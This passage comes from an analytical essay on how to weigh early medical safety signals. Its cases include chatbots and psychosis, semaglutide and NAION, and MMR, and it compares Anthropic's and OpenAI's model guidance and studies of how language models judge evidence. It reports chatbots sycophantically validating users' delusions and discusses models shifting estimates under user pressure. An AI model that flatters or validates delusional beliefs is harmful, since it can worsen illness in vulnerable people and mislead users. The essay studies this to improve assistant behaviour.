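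Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. This could mean that chatbots are most harmful early in an illness, that people use them more as they fall ill, or that doctors ask more questions about what preceded a first episode. However, 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before.

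*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through its website. About half came from the users themselves and half from relatives, partners or others. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, most often that the AI was conscious, and that the chatbot had validated the delusions in 50 of these. Four accounts described a suicide. The accounts came from people who already blamed a chatbot, and the researchers call their findings "preliminary signal detection".

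An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 32% of all the accounts and in 55% of those that users wrote about themselves. The form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the lower figure does not show that chatbots mostly harm healthy people.

The timing is suggestive but hard to interpret. In most of the 86 dated accounts, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. However, the support group opened its survey in August 2025, and a new survey mostly attracts people with recent experiences. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of their 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but that period made up 23 of the study's 40 months, and chatbot use was growing throughout.

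### What OpenAI's 0.07% means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates that this is about 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users.

This figure is a prevalence, the share of people who show signs during a period, whenever their illness began. We can't use it to judge cause without a background rate like the one in the AstraZeneca observed-to-expected analysis. The background rate here would be the rate among non-users, measured in the same way, which OpenAI did not provide.

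A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing number. Assume that 30 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness for the first time each year. The real rate varies with age, place and definition. Even if ChatGPT were harmless, 240,000 of its 800 million users would then fall ill each year, or about 4,600 a week. OpenAI's 560,000 is 120 times as many, but it also includes people who have been ill for months or years. For a steady population:

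prevalence ≈ new cases per year × average duration in years

If 0.03% of people became ill each year and showed signs for an average of 2.3 years, the expected prevalence would be 0.03% × 2.3, or 0.07%, which would match OpenAI's figure without any effect from ChatGPT. If they showed signs for only three months, it would be 0.0075%, about a ninth of OpenAI's figure. Doubling the assumed rate of new illness would halve the duration needed to match 0.07%. OpenAI's figure also covers mania, and including it would raise the expected prevalence.

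False positives could also account for much of the total. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some to detect rare conversations. Suppose 0.02% of users really show signs, and the system finds them all but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would flag 0.07% of users, five in seven of them wrongly.

Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimate is a share of users in a single week, so they are wrong to write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's. The Danish study's 38 patients make up 0.07% of its total, but that number covers all kinds of psychiatric harm and matches OpenAI's only by coincidence.

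### Four explanations and how to separate them

Chatbots might cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness that had already started. They might supply the subject matter for delusions that would have arisen anyway. People might also use chatbots more because they are becoming ill (reverse causation). Sarma compares this to a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it.

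| Explanation | Number of first episodes | Order of events | Effect of a less agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cause new illness | Rises with heavy use | Heavy use comes before any symptoms | Fewer people fall ill |
| Chatbots worsen illness | Little change, but episodes start earlier or last longer | Symptoms come first and grow after the chatbot agrees | Milder or shorter episodes |
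| Chatbots supply the content | No change | Delusions take up themes from conversations | Same illness, different themes |
| Illness increases chatbot use | No change | Changes in mood, sleep or thinking come before heavy use | No change |

More than one explanation can be true, even of the same patient. The idea that AI supplies the content of delusions has clear support. Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but whose records did not mention any chatbot use, which suggests that people can have such delusions without talking to a chatbot.

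Reverse causation also has direct support. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them for early symptoms of psychosis. Among the 846 who had used chatbots, 22% of high scorers used them several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. High scorers were also more likely to regard a chatbot as a therapist (46% against 22%) and to agree that AI gave them facts about people working to harm them (17% against 3%). The survey measured everything at once, so it cannot show whether the symptoms or the frequent use came first. A high score is also not a diagnosis, since 28% of the sample scored high.

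These figures show how chatbots could appear to cause psychosis even if they don't. In the survey, 47% of people who used chatbots several times a day had high scores, compared with 26% of less frequent users. Suppose high scorers develop psychosis at ten times the rate of other people, and chatbots have no effect. Frequent users would still develop it about 1.6 times as often as the rest, so a study that found a ratio of 1.6 without accounting for earlier symptoms would not be evidence of harm.

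The case that chatbots worsen illness rests mainly on how they respond to people who are already deluded. Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT psychotic and ordinary prompts, and clinicians rated the 474 replies without knowing which version produced each one. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* reports that, with the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones (95% interval 12 to 54). *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how false beliefs grow in conversations and found that the strongest influence was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies, so a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong even if the chatbot has stopped flattering the user. Both studies make harm more plausible, but neither shows what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

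National statistics on psychosis would not easily settle the question. At the assumed rate, a region of 1.4 million people would have about 420 first episodes a year, and chance alone would move that number up or down by about 20. A 5% increase would add only 21 cases, which would be very hard to detect. Larger populations would reduce the role of chance, but changes in diagnosis or drug use could easily produce a 5% change.

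A better study would measure symptoms first and then follow people over time, but it would have to be very large. If 13% of participants used chatbots several times a day, as in Buck and Maheux's survey, a study of 100,000 people would include 13,000 such users. About four of them would develop psychosis in a year if chatbots had no effect, and about eight if heavy use doubled the risk. Researchers could save time by starting with patients and using dated chat logs to see whether symptoms or heavy use came first. Sarma's group is inviting psychiatric patients to donate their logs. Østergaard has called for experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use chatbots, which could test the proposed mechanisms without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

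### When the assistant's maker holds the data

Chatbot companies could run some of these studies much faster than universities. They have dated logs from hundreds of millions of people and know when each user received a new version of the model. If a company introduced a less sycophantic version to randomly chosen users first, it could compare signs of delusion between those users and the rest. It would still need health records, with users' consent, to learn who became ill.

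The same companies have an obvious interest in the result, and they train the assistants that people ask about it. OpenAI wrote the definitions behind its 0.07%, ran the measurement and chose what to publish. It also reported that a new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI designed that test and an automated system scored it. Clinicians working with the company found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. Newer models also did better in Shen and colleagues' test, which offers some outside support, but they still responded worse to psychotic prompts than to ordinary ones.

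A conflict of interest is a reason to want independent data, but it does not show that a figure is false. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented a number that produced headlines about half a million users in crisis. Selective publication is a bigger worry. Suppose a company would publish a reassuring study 80% of the time and a damaging one 40% of the time. If outsiders knew that it had finished a study, silence would be three times as likely if the result was damaging (60% against 20%). But if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the study exists, the ratio falls to 1.04. Outsiders can therefore learn little from silence unless they know what the company has studied, which is a good argument for making companies register such studies in advance.

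Critics and independent researchers can have conflicts too. The head of the Human Line Project co-wrote the paper based on its survey, and two other authors receive OpenAI funding for unrelated research. An assistant should examine the evidence itself rather than judge it by either side's conflicts. It should disclose its maker's interest and rely where possible on hospital records and other data that the maker does not control. An assistant from one of OpenAI's competitors should also be careful with the finding that ChatGPT accounts for 68% of the survey's reports. Morrin and colleagues point out that this may simply reflect ChatGPT's market share.

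Shen and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to a person who appears psychotic. This is different from testing whether an assistant accurately answers "Can chatbots cause psychosis?" A model could handle a deluded user gently and still tell a worried parent that there is "no evidence" of harm.

### What it is reasonable to believe in December 2026

Experts disagree less than they seem to, partly because they are answering different questions. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can trigger delusions in people prone to mental illness. Sarma thinks chatbots are unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but might make an episode worse or bring it on sooner. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

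That conclusion is right about proof, but an assistant still has to say how likely each claim is. The ranges below are judgements, meant to cover the estimates a careful reader could defend.

| Claim | Belief before the reports | Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Belief now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots worsen delusions in some people who are already ill or becoming ill | 50% | 3 to 10 | 75–91% |
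| Chatbots cause psychosis in some people who would otherwise have stayed well | 10–25% | 2 to 4 | 18–57% |
| Chatbots have raised the number of first psychotic episodes by at least 10% | 2–10% | about 1 | 2–10% |

The claim that chatbots worsen existing psychosis has a high initial probability because delusions plausibly grow when someone keeps agreeing with them. Chatbots do this in the chat logs, and doctors in two countries have recorded apparent harm. The evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill is much weaker. It consists mainly of the cases of the Danish student and the three Vanderbilt patients, along with unverified accounts, and reverse causation could explain many of these.

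The evidence hardly changes the probability of a 10% rise in first episodes. At the assumed background rate, such a rise would mean three extra cases per 100,000 people a year, and none of these studies counted new cases in a whole population.

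## What an assistant should say about an early signal

Nobody yet knows whether chatbots make healthy people psychotic, so an assistant that answers the question today may turn out to be wrong. The same was true of anyone who answered questions about the earlier cases while they were still unresolved. The table shows what a careful person could have established at the time. The GLP-1 drugs have two rows because they produced two signals, and the coronavirus represents the outbreaks.

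| Signal and date | Background rate | Detection power behind the reassurance | Independence of the reports | What the consensus rested on | Cost if true but dismissed; if false but believed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca vaccine and rare clots, March 2021 | Very low (about 1.4 brain-vein clots expected under age 50) | Low, because the comparison covered all clots | Good (doctors in several countries) | Counts of common clots | Wrong treatment for clots; people left unvaccinated | Confirmed |
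| Semaglutide and suicidal thoughts, July 2024 | High (about 1% of trial participants) | Fairly high for a doubling | Poor after the news coverage | Trials and health records | Patients not warned; effective treatment abandoned | Large increase refuted |
| Semaglutide and NAION, July 2024 | Low (2 to 10 per 100,000 people over 50 a year) | Very low | Limited (one clinic) | Trials too small to find it | Sight lost without warning; diabetes left untreated | Association supported, cause unproven |
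| MMR and autism, 1999 | High (about 25 coincidences a year in Britain) | Low then, very high by 2019 | Poor (publicity and a lawsuit) | Small early studies | Children harmed; measles outbreaks | Refuted |
| Coronavirus spreading between people, 14 January 2020 | Low, though families can share a source | Low (preliminary inquiries) | Good, but mostly hidden from the public | Two weeks of incomplete data | An uncontrolled epidemic; some wasted precautions | Confirmed |
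| Bacteria and stomach ulcers, 1984 | Uncertain, since people without ulcers also carry the bacteria | Very low | Good (laboratories in several countries) | Evidence about acid, not infection | Ulcers that keep returning; needless antibiotics | Confirmed |
| Chatbots and psychosis in healthy people, December 2026 | Perhaps 30 new cases per 100,000 people a year | Low | Poor (publicity and self-selection) | No settled consensus | Preventable illness; loss of a useful tool | Unresolved |

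### Which features separated true signals from false ones

An early signal was more likely to be right when the event was rare and distinctive. Few people have clots in the brain's veins together with low platelets, and few healthy young men had caught Pneumocystis pneumonia before AIDS. Suicidal thoughts and the first signs of autism are common enough that many reports can arise by coincidence. Ulcers are common too, so Marshall and Warren needed a different kind of evidence. They found the bacterium in every patient with a duodenal ulcer in their study.

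Independent reports also made the early signals about clots and ulcers more credible. Norwegian and German doctors described the same clots within days of each other, and microbiologists in other countries found the ulcer bacterium in their own patients. Parents' reports blaming MMR were less independent, because many of those parents had read the same newspapers.

The best evidence for a claim was that it had passed a test it could have failed. Almost all the vaccine patients had antibodies against PF4, which supported the claim that the vaccine caused their clots. The claim that vaccination causes autism failed its test, because autism was no more common among vaccinated Danish children than among unvaccinated ones. Unfortunately, such tests often take years, so their results are least likely to be available when people first ask.

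The number of reports was a poor guide to whether a signal was true. Five patients were enough to reveal AIDS, while more than 5,000 American families claimed compensation for autism that vaccines had probably not caused. A plausible mechanism was a poor guide too. The MMR theory was plausible because measles can infect the brain, whereas the FDA has found no mechanism in animal data for NAION. Experts doubted both Marshall, who was right, and Wakefield, who was wrong. Officials gave similar reassurances whether a claim later proved true or false.

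The 1976 swine flu shows the risk of relying on these features too mechanically. The evidence of an outbreak at Fort Dix was excellent, but it was only weak evidence of a coming pandemic. An assistant has to check that the reports support the particular claim a user is asking about, and not just a milder one. These cases are also famous and were chosen with hindsight, so they can help an assistant decide what to look for, but they can't be used to estimate how often each feature misleads.

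### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two AI companies have published documents describing how their models should handle such questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should be "calibrated", with confidence that matches the evidence, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also disagree with experts when it has good reason to. The constitution condemns "epistemic cowardice", or giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

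OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to answer factual questions from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". Where there are several views, a model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

An assistant asked about the migraine tablet breaks the rules in both documents if it knows about the three patients with hearing loss and says only that "there is no evidence." Askell and colleagues count technically true statements and selective emphasis as deception if they create a false impression. OpenAI treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a lie of omission.

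The instructions differ when a view is widely accepted but poorly tested. Neither company has published answers to the questions below, so the table shows the answers each document would most naturally lead to.

| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Is COVID-19 airborne? (March 2020) | Airborne spread is quite possible, and WHO's denial goes beyond its evidence | Most experts think droplets are the main route, though some disagree |
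| Can semaglutide cause NAION? (July 2024) | A best estimate, although regulators have not taken a position | One study suggests a link, which nobody has confirmed |
| Does MMR cause autism? (December 2025) | No, despite the CDC's new page | No, because large cohort studies have the strongest support |

The two agree about MMR because OpenAI's wording refers to scientific support, not to the most recent agency statement. They differ most about airborne spread, where acceptance and evidence favored different views. The Model Spec gives both as reasons to give a view more attention, but does not explain which should count for more when they conflict.

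For early signals, Anthropic's standard is closer to right, because a consensus on an untested question contains little information. But the standard depends heavily on the model's judgement. A model that overrates weak studies could contradict the experts and still rate its own answers as calibrated. OpenAI's approach limits that damage, but a model that follows it will repeat official mistakes until they are corrected.

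OpenAI's document is more specific about when to mention uncertainty. A model should do so whenever the uncertainty would or should affect what the user does, and should be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. One of its examples also suits early signals. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model should describe what reports suggest and add that neither company has confirmed it. Dismissing the matter as "all just speculation" counts as a violation.

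The Model Spec also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. An assistant can't decide when to hedge from this ranking alone. Suppose a claim has a 17% probability of being true, and a right denial earns 2 points if confident and 1 if hedged. If a wrong denial loses the same number of points, a confident "no" averages 1.32 points and a hedged one 0.66. Hedging scores higher only if a confident mistake loses more than about 6 points while a hedged one still loses 1. A penalty that large is reasonable when the mistake could make someone lose their sight.

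OpenAI has since revised the document. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A larger revision on 29 October organised the guidance around five values, which are meant to help models judge situations that their instructions do not cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says includes being truthful about uncertainty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A signal that regulators have not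 yet examined would make a better example.

### Should an assistant simply defer to the consensus?

A cautious developer might prefer an assistant that reports the official position and never offers an estimate of its own. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Experts hold more evidence than the assistant does.
2. The assistant cannot examine patients or check whether reports are true.
3. Its errors repeat across millions of conversations.

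Experts often have evidence that others lack. In March 2021 EMA had confidential case reports and could question the doctors who wrote them. But experts have often not examined the question at all. Of the 63 suspected side effects that Loke's group followed up, 52 still had no detailed evaluation almost six years later, so there was no such review to defer to. Experts may also be slow to announce what they know, as EMA was when it kept the wording "not proven, but is possible" after its advisers had become much more confident.

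An assistant can usually check what an official statement cites and then treat the statement as evidence. A defender of deference may object that an assistant can't know when officials are lagging behind, and that if it often guessed they were, it would often be wrong. This is a good objection to an assistant that relies on guesses, but not to one that can check. Suppose a regulator that had examined good data would report "no link" 95% of the time if a drug was harmless and 30% of the time if it was harmful. Its statement would have a likelihood ratio of 0.32 and would lower a 17% probability of harm to about 6%. Silence from a regulator that had not looked should barely change the estimate.

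The premise that an assistant cannot examine patients is also true, but it matters more for some questions than for others. Whether a drug can cause hearing loss is a question about many people, and the officials who answer it do not examine the user either. Whether the drug caused this user's hearing loss does require an examination, and an assistant that cannot do one also has no basis for reassuring the user that nothing is wrong. The defender can add that an assistant may be unable to tell a genuine report from an invented one. That is a reason to give an anonymous post a likelihood ratio near 1, but a much weaker reason to ignore a case series from a named hospital.

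An assistant can repeat the same error to everyone who asks. Suppose a million people ask a question that any adviser has a 10% chance of getting wrong. If they ask different doctors who err independently, about 100,000 people get a wrong answer. If they all ask one assistant that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody does and a 10% chance that everyone does. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but concentrated errors can be much worse, because a measles outbreak, for example, needs many unvaccinated children in the same place. Patients may also discover a mistake when their doctors disagree, which can't happen if they all get the same answer.

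However, an assistant that defers repeats errors on the same scale. In March 2020 it would have told everyone who asked that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". The best reply in defense of deferring is that official errors are easier to correct, since every deferring assistant with access to current sources would change its answer when WHO changed its page. That is an advantage, but WHO took two years to change its position fully. An assistant can keep much of the advantage by always stating the official position next to its own estimate, so that users can see where the two differ.

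Because an assistant talks to so many people, its answers can also change the evidence it later relies on, a problem individual doctors rarely face. The WHO database's signal for semaglutide and suicidal thoughts consisted of about 29 more reports than expected. An assistant that mentioned the suspicion to a million users and prompted 30 of them to file a report could have produced that signal by itself.

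Askell and colleagues use similar premises for a different purpose. They point out that Claude often lacks context, cannot always verify claims and may repeat its errors across conversations, and they conclude that it should be very reluctant to take drastic action on its own, such as alerting the authorities to a suspected fraud. They also want it to be wary of promoting its own views to so many people, but they do not conclude that it should hide its beliefs. This distinction seems right. The argument for deference supports following the consensus closely where good studies have tested the question and being cautious about recommending unusual actions, but not withholding an honest estimate where no one has done such studies.

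### An answering procedure

The cases suggest seven steps for answering a question about an early signal.

1. Establish which meaning of "no evidence" applies. Either nobody has looked, or the studies were too weak, or good studies found nothing, or evidence exists that officials discount.
2. Work out what researchers would have seen by now if the claim were true. This depends on how many people they studied, for how long, and whether they looked for the event.
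3. Weigh the reports. The assistant should compare them with the background rate, ask whether they are independent, look for distinguishing marks and check whether they came before or after the publicity.
4. Give a probability or a range for a definite claim. "Semaglutide doubles the rate of suicidal thoughts" can be wrong, but "there may be a link" hardly can.
5. Separate belief from advice. A 6% chance of a harm can justify telling people about its warning signs without justifying the end of a useful treatment.
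6. Name the finding that would change the answer, such as a national study with a particular result.
7. Tell people who may have been affected where to report it. In the United States this is the FDA's MedWatch programme and in Britain the Yellow Card scheme. A report is more useful if it states when the symptoms began and whether the person had already heard of the suspicion.

The assistant should also date its answer. The CDC's page on autism and the FDA's labels for hormone therapy both changed within the past 13 months, so an answer based on old training data could misstate either one. OpenAI's 2025 document lists outdated information as one reason for a model to express uncertainty.

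Giving a number is the step most likely to meet resistance. The same document advises models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". A number can suggest more precision than a rough judgement deserves, and some worried patients would rather not have one. But "it might" can describe a 2% chance or a 40% chance, which should lead to different decisions. A wide range conveys the uncertainty while still showing roughly how large the chance is. The advice also has the lowest level of authority in the document, so context can override it. OpenAI may have dropped it in October 2026, when it removed much of its detailed style guidance.

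### Two answers dated July 2024

The seven steps are mostly work for the assistant to do before it replies. A worried person needs only the results, in a few short paragraphs. Suppose a woman who takes Wegovy to lose weight asks in July 2024 whether it can cause suicidal thoughts. A good answer might read:

> Wegovy probably doesn't cause suicidal thoughts. Regulators have received about 150 reports of suicidal thoughts or self-harm from people taking this type of drug, but many people have such thoughts without it. In trials of a closely related drug, about 1% of people had suicidal thoughts whether they took the drug or a placebo. A large study of health records found no increase with semaglutide, the substance in Wegovy. European and American regulators have found no link, although the FDA cannot rule out a small risk and Wegovy's US label still carries a warning. I'd put the chance that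 semaglutide doubles the risk at about 2%. We know less about people with serious mental illness, because trials usually exclude them. I would change my view if a large study that accounted for earlier mental illness found a clear increase. If you become depressed or have suicidal thoughts, it's important to contact your doctor or a crisis line straight away, whatever the cause. You can also report it to the FDA's MedWatch programme.

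The 2% comes from a rough calculation. It starts at 10% because older weight-loss drugs had raised similar concerns. The reports get a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, because such thoughts are common and the news had encouraged people to report them. The liraglutide trials had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a doubling and did not detect one, which gives a ratio of about 0.26. The study of health records could easily have been biased, so it gets a moderate ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios gives a probability of 1.7%. The probability would be higher for someone who doubted that results for liraglutide apply to semaglutide.

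Now suppose a man of 60 who takes Ozempic for type 2 diabetes asks in the same month whether it could make him go blind:

> Semaglutide might cause NAION, a rare optic nerve injury that can permanently damage the sight in one eye, but nobody has tested this properly yet. Eye specialists in Boston have just reported that, among their patients with diabetes, those on semaglutide developed NAION about four times as often as those on other drugs. The study covered a single specialist clinic, and the kind of patients that doctors send there may explain part of the difference. Trials of the drug were too small to settle the question, and regulators have not reached a conclusion. I'd put the chance that semaglutide causes NAION at between 5% and 20%. Even if it makes NAION four times as common, roughly 10 to 40 in every 100,000 people over 50 would develop it each year. I wouldn't stop a drug that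 is controlling your diabetes because of this study. If you suddenly lose vision in one eye, you would need emergency care, and it would help to ask your doctor to report it. If you have already had NAION, I'd talk to your doctor now about whether to continue. We should learn more from studies of whole countries, and a doubled rate in one of them would make me much more confident that the link is real.

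Both answers begin with a direct reply, and they differ mainly because researchers had tested one claim and not the other. Later studies supported a link with NAION, but that does not make 5% to 20% a bad estimate. If an assistant gives ten similar claims a 10% chance each, about one of them should be true. The advice the man received was also sound whether or not the drug was the cause.

### When the user is the case report

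Many people who ask about a side effect believe they have had it. Suppose a woman with diabetes writes in December 2026 that she woke up this morning unable to see out of one eye, and that she is sure semaglutide caused it. The assistant should first tell her to get emergency care, because she needs to be examined urgently whatever the cause.

Her message then raises two separate questions. By now there is fairly good evidence that semaglutide is associated with NAION, but that does not settle what happened to her. If a drug multiplies a risk by R and simply adds new cases to the usual ones, the share of users' cases that it causes is:

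(R − 1) ÷ R

With the Danish estimate of 2.19, the share is 1.19 ÷ 2.19, or 54%. So even if the whole association is causal and a doctor confirms that she has NAION, the chance that she would have developed it anyway is close to even. The assistant can tell her that semaglutide is a plausible cause and that nobody can be sure in a single case. She may instead have a different eye condition, in which case the 54% does not apply.

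Her story should hardly change the assistant's estimate of whether semaglutide causes NAION in general. At the Danish rate for people not taking semaglutide, a million people with diabetes who take the drug would have about 93 cases a year even if it didn't cause NAION. An assistant with very many users should expect to hear from some of the people affected. Her case is more useful to a regulator, who can compare it with others and with the number of people taking the drug.

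Some personal stories deserve more weight, such as one in which a symptom went away when the person stopped taking the drug and came back when they restarted it. An assistant should therefore ask about timing, other medicines and whether the symptom has come back. It should not suggest restarting the drug to find out.

### When the user presses for agreement

Suppose the man with diabetes writes five more times that Ozempic obviously causes blindness and that the assistant is protecting drug companies. An assistant that started at 6% and treated each message as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise its estimate to about 33%, even though the messages contain no new information about the drug.

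Both companies warn against this. OpenAI's 2025 document tells models not to change their position on factual matters solely to agree with a user, and Askell and colleagues oppose "empty validation". A man who wants to hear that the drug is completely safe should get the same range of 5% to 20%.

OpenAI's example of polite firmness is a reply to a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The model says that this contradicts the scientific consensus and that it is not there to persuade anyone. For an early signal, an appeal to consensus would overstate how settled the question is. The assistant would do better to say that it still thinks the link is unlikely but possible, briefly repeat why, and invite the user to send any study it has missed.

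The assistant also has to be willing to change its mind when a user sends new evidence. In August 2024, the woman on Wegovy could have come back with Schoretsanitis and colleagues' new analysis of suicidality reports. Publicity may have inflated the number of reports, but with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the analysis would still have raised the assistant's estimate of the probability of a link from about 2% to about 3%. The assistant should tell her that the study counts slightly in favour of a link, and that stronger studies still count against one.

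The procedure does not suit someone who seems to be losing touch with reality. A person who believes that newsreaders can hear their thoughts is not reporting an early signal, and a probability estimate would not help. OpenAI's guidance is to acknowledge the person's feelings without affirming the belief. In its example, the model gently asks whether there were times when the newsreaders didn't mention what the person was thinking. If the person is distressed, it suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

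## How well language models judge the strength of medical evidence

To follow the seven-step procedure, an assistant must be able to tell strong evidence from weak and know how old its information is. Researchers have tested several parts of this ability since 2025, mostly on models that were small or have since been replaced by stronger ones. The results are therefore more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes models make than for estimating how often today's leading models make them.

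### Stating how strong the evidence is

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. The largest had 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small compared with leading models. The study asked each model to rate the evidence behind one-sentence medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six models gave no usable grades. Among the rest, the median model picked the right grade 22% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would, and seeing eight graded examples first did not help. The models' ranking of claims also had almost no relationship to the correct one, with a median rank correlation of −0.03, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

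Tayebi Arasteh then looked for the grades inside the models. As a model reads a claim, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something from these numbers without changing the model. For a list of activations h, this probe calculates a score for each grade k:

score for grade k = (wₖ · h) + bₖ

It then converts the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The weights wₖ and constants bₖ come from fitting the formula to about 14,400 claims with known grades. Tayebi Arasteh tested the probe on 3,093 others. Given a random claim with a certain grade and a random claim without it, the probe gave the first a higher score for that grade about 72% of the time, averaged over the four grades. Guessing would achieve 50%.

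Further tests suggest that the probe had mostly learned which wording goes with which grade in one collection of claims, so its accuracy may not mean that the models encode the strength of evidence but fail to report it. Official recommendations and summaries of single trials, for example, use different language, and a claim's source largely determined its grade. A classifier that used only counts of words and word fragments, with no language model, scored 79%. Adding the activations to the word counts made its predictions worse, and the smallest model's activations worked best. When Tayebi Arasteh fitted the probe to two grading systems and tested it on a third, it scored 52%, close to guessing.

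The comparison also favored the probe over the models' stated grades. About 96% of the graded claims described single trials from an automated database. Their grades depended on how each trial's estimated risk of bias ranked within the database, and even the best trials counted only as "moderate". Nobody could work out that ranking from one sentence. The probe could learn such conventions from thousands of examples, while the models saw eight at most. Even so, the median probe chose the right grade only 47% of the time, compared with the 48.5% that always answering "low" would have achieved on the test claims.

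The grade one of these models gives an isolated claim is therefore unreliable. But the study is weak evidence that models have an accurate hidden judgement they could be trained to express.

Wording also affects how models rate findings. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) took 18 published conclusions and presented each as an unqualified statement ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". The study asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate how credible each statement was and how widely it applied, and collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople found the unqualified statements more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. A model that summarises the Boston eye study as "semaglutide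 causes NAION" could treat its own summary as stronger evidence than the study provides.

### Drawing conclusions from studies

An assistant with a search tool can read the underlying studies. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2026), Polzak, Lozano and colleagues gave 25 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about what the reviews had concluded. The possible answers were that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, that the effect was uncertain, or that the data were insufficient. DeepSeek V3 answered 62% correctly (95% interval 56% to 68%), the highest score among the models, and GPT-4.1 scored 60%. The best of the clinicians who tried the same task under time limits scored higher, but still below 75%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

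One question asked whether more people survive when untrained bystanders give continuous chest compressions than when they pause for rescue breaths. A model answered that there was no difference, because none of the three trials had found a significant one. But when the Cochrane reviewers combined the trials, survival was 1.21 times as high with continuous compressions (1.01 to 1.46). If the trials had been equally large and had each found this ratio, each one's interval would have run from about 0.9 to 1.7, which includes 1, or no difference. The model had treated three inconclusive results as three findings of no effect, the same mistake that underlies one of the four meanings of "no evidence".

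In another example, the model's answer relied too heavily on weak evidence. Two trials examined whether starting HIV drugs early raises the risk of an inflammatory reaction in people with a fungal infection. One found no significant difference and the other found a higher risk. The model answered "higher", but the reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases, the reaction is hard to diagnose objectively, and the doctors assessing patients knew which treatment each had received.

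Across all the models, accuracy was lowest when the right answer was "uncertain effect". Polzak and colleagues conclude that every model lacked scepticism towards poor studies. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem, nor did extra training on medical texts.

Polzak and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when all the studies agreed with the review, but only 41% when none did. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model follows individual studies and cannot weigh them, because they had used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed. The comparison therefore partly measures the model's consistency with itself. The questions also compare treatments in published studies, so they do not test how a model would weigh three case reports against a small trial.

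### Evidence that could not be true

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 of the same questions and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. They tested nine models, including the smaller models GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

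The models sometimes treated the absurd replacements as implausible when they hadn't been given the altered trials, but once they had the trials, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatment. A prompt urging scepticism helped little. On average, each model chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the replacements than for the real treatment. When the replacement was a poison, up to 80% of the explanations showed no hesitation. In one case, a model accounted for a SIM card by suggesting it might be a "flat, possibly absorbable" material.

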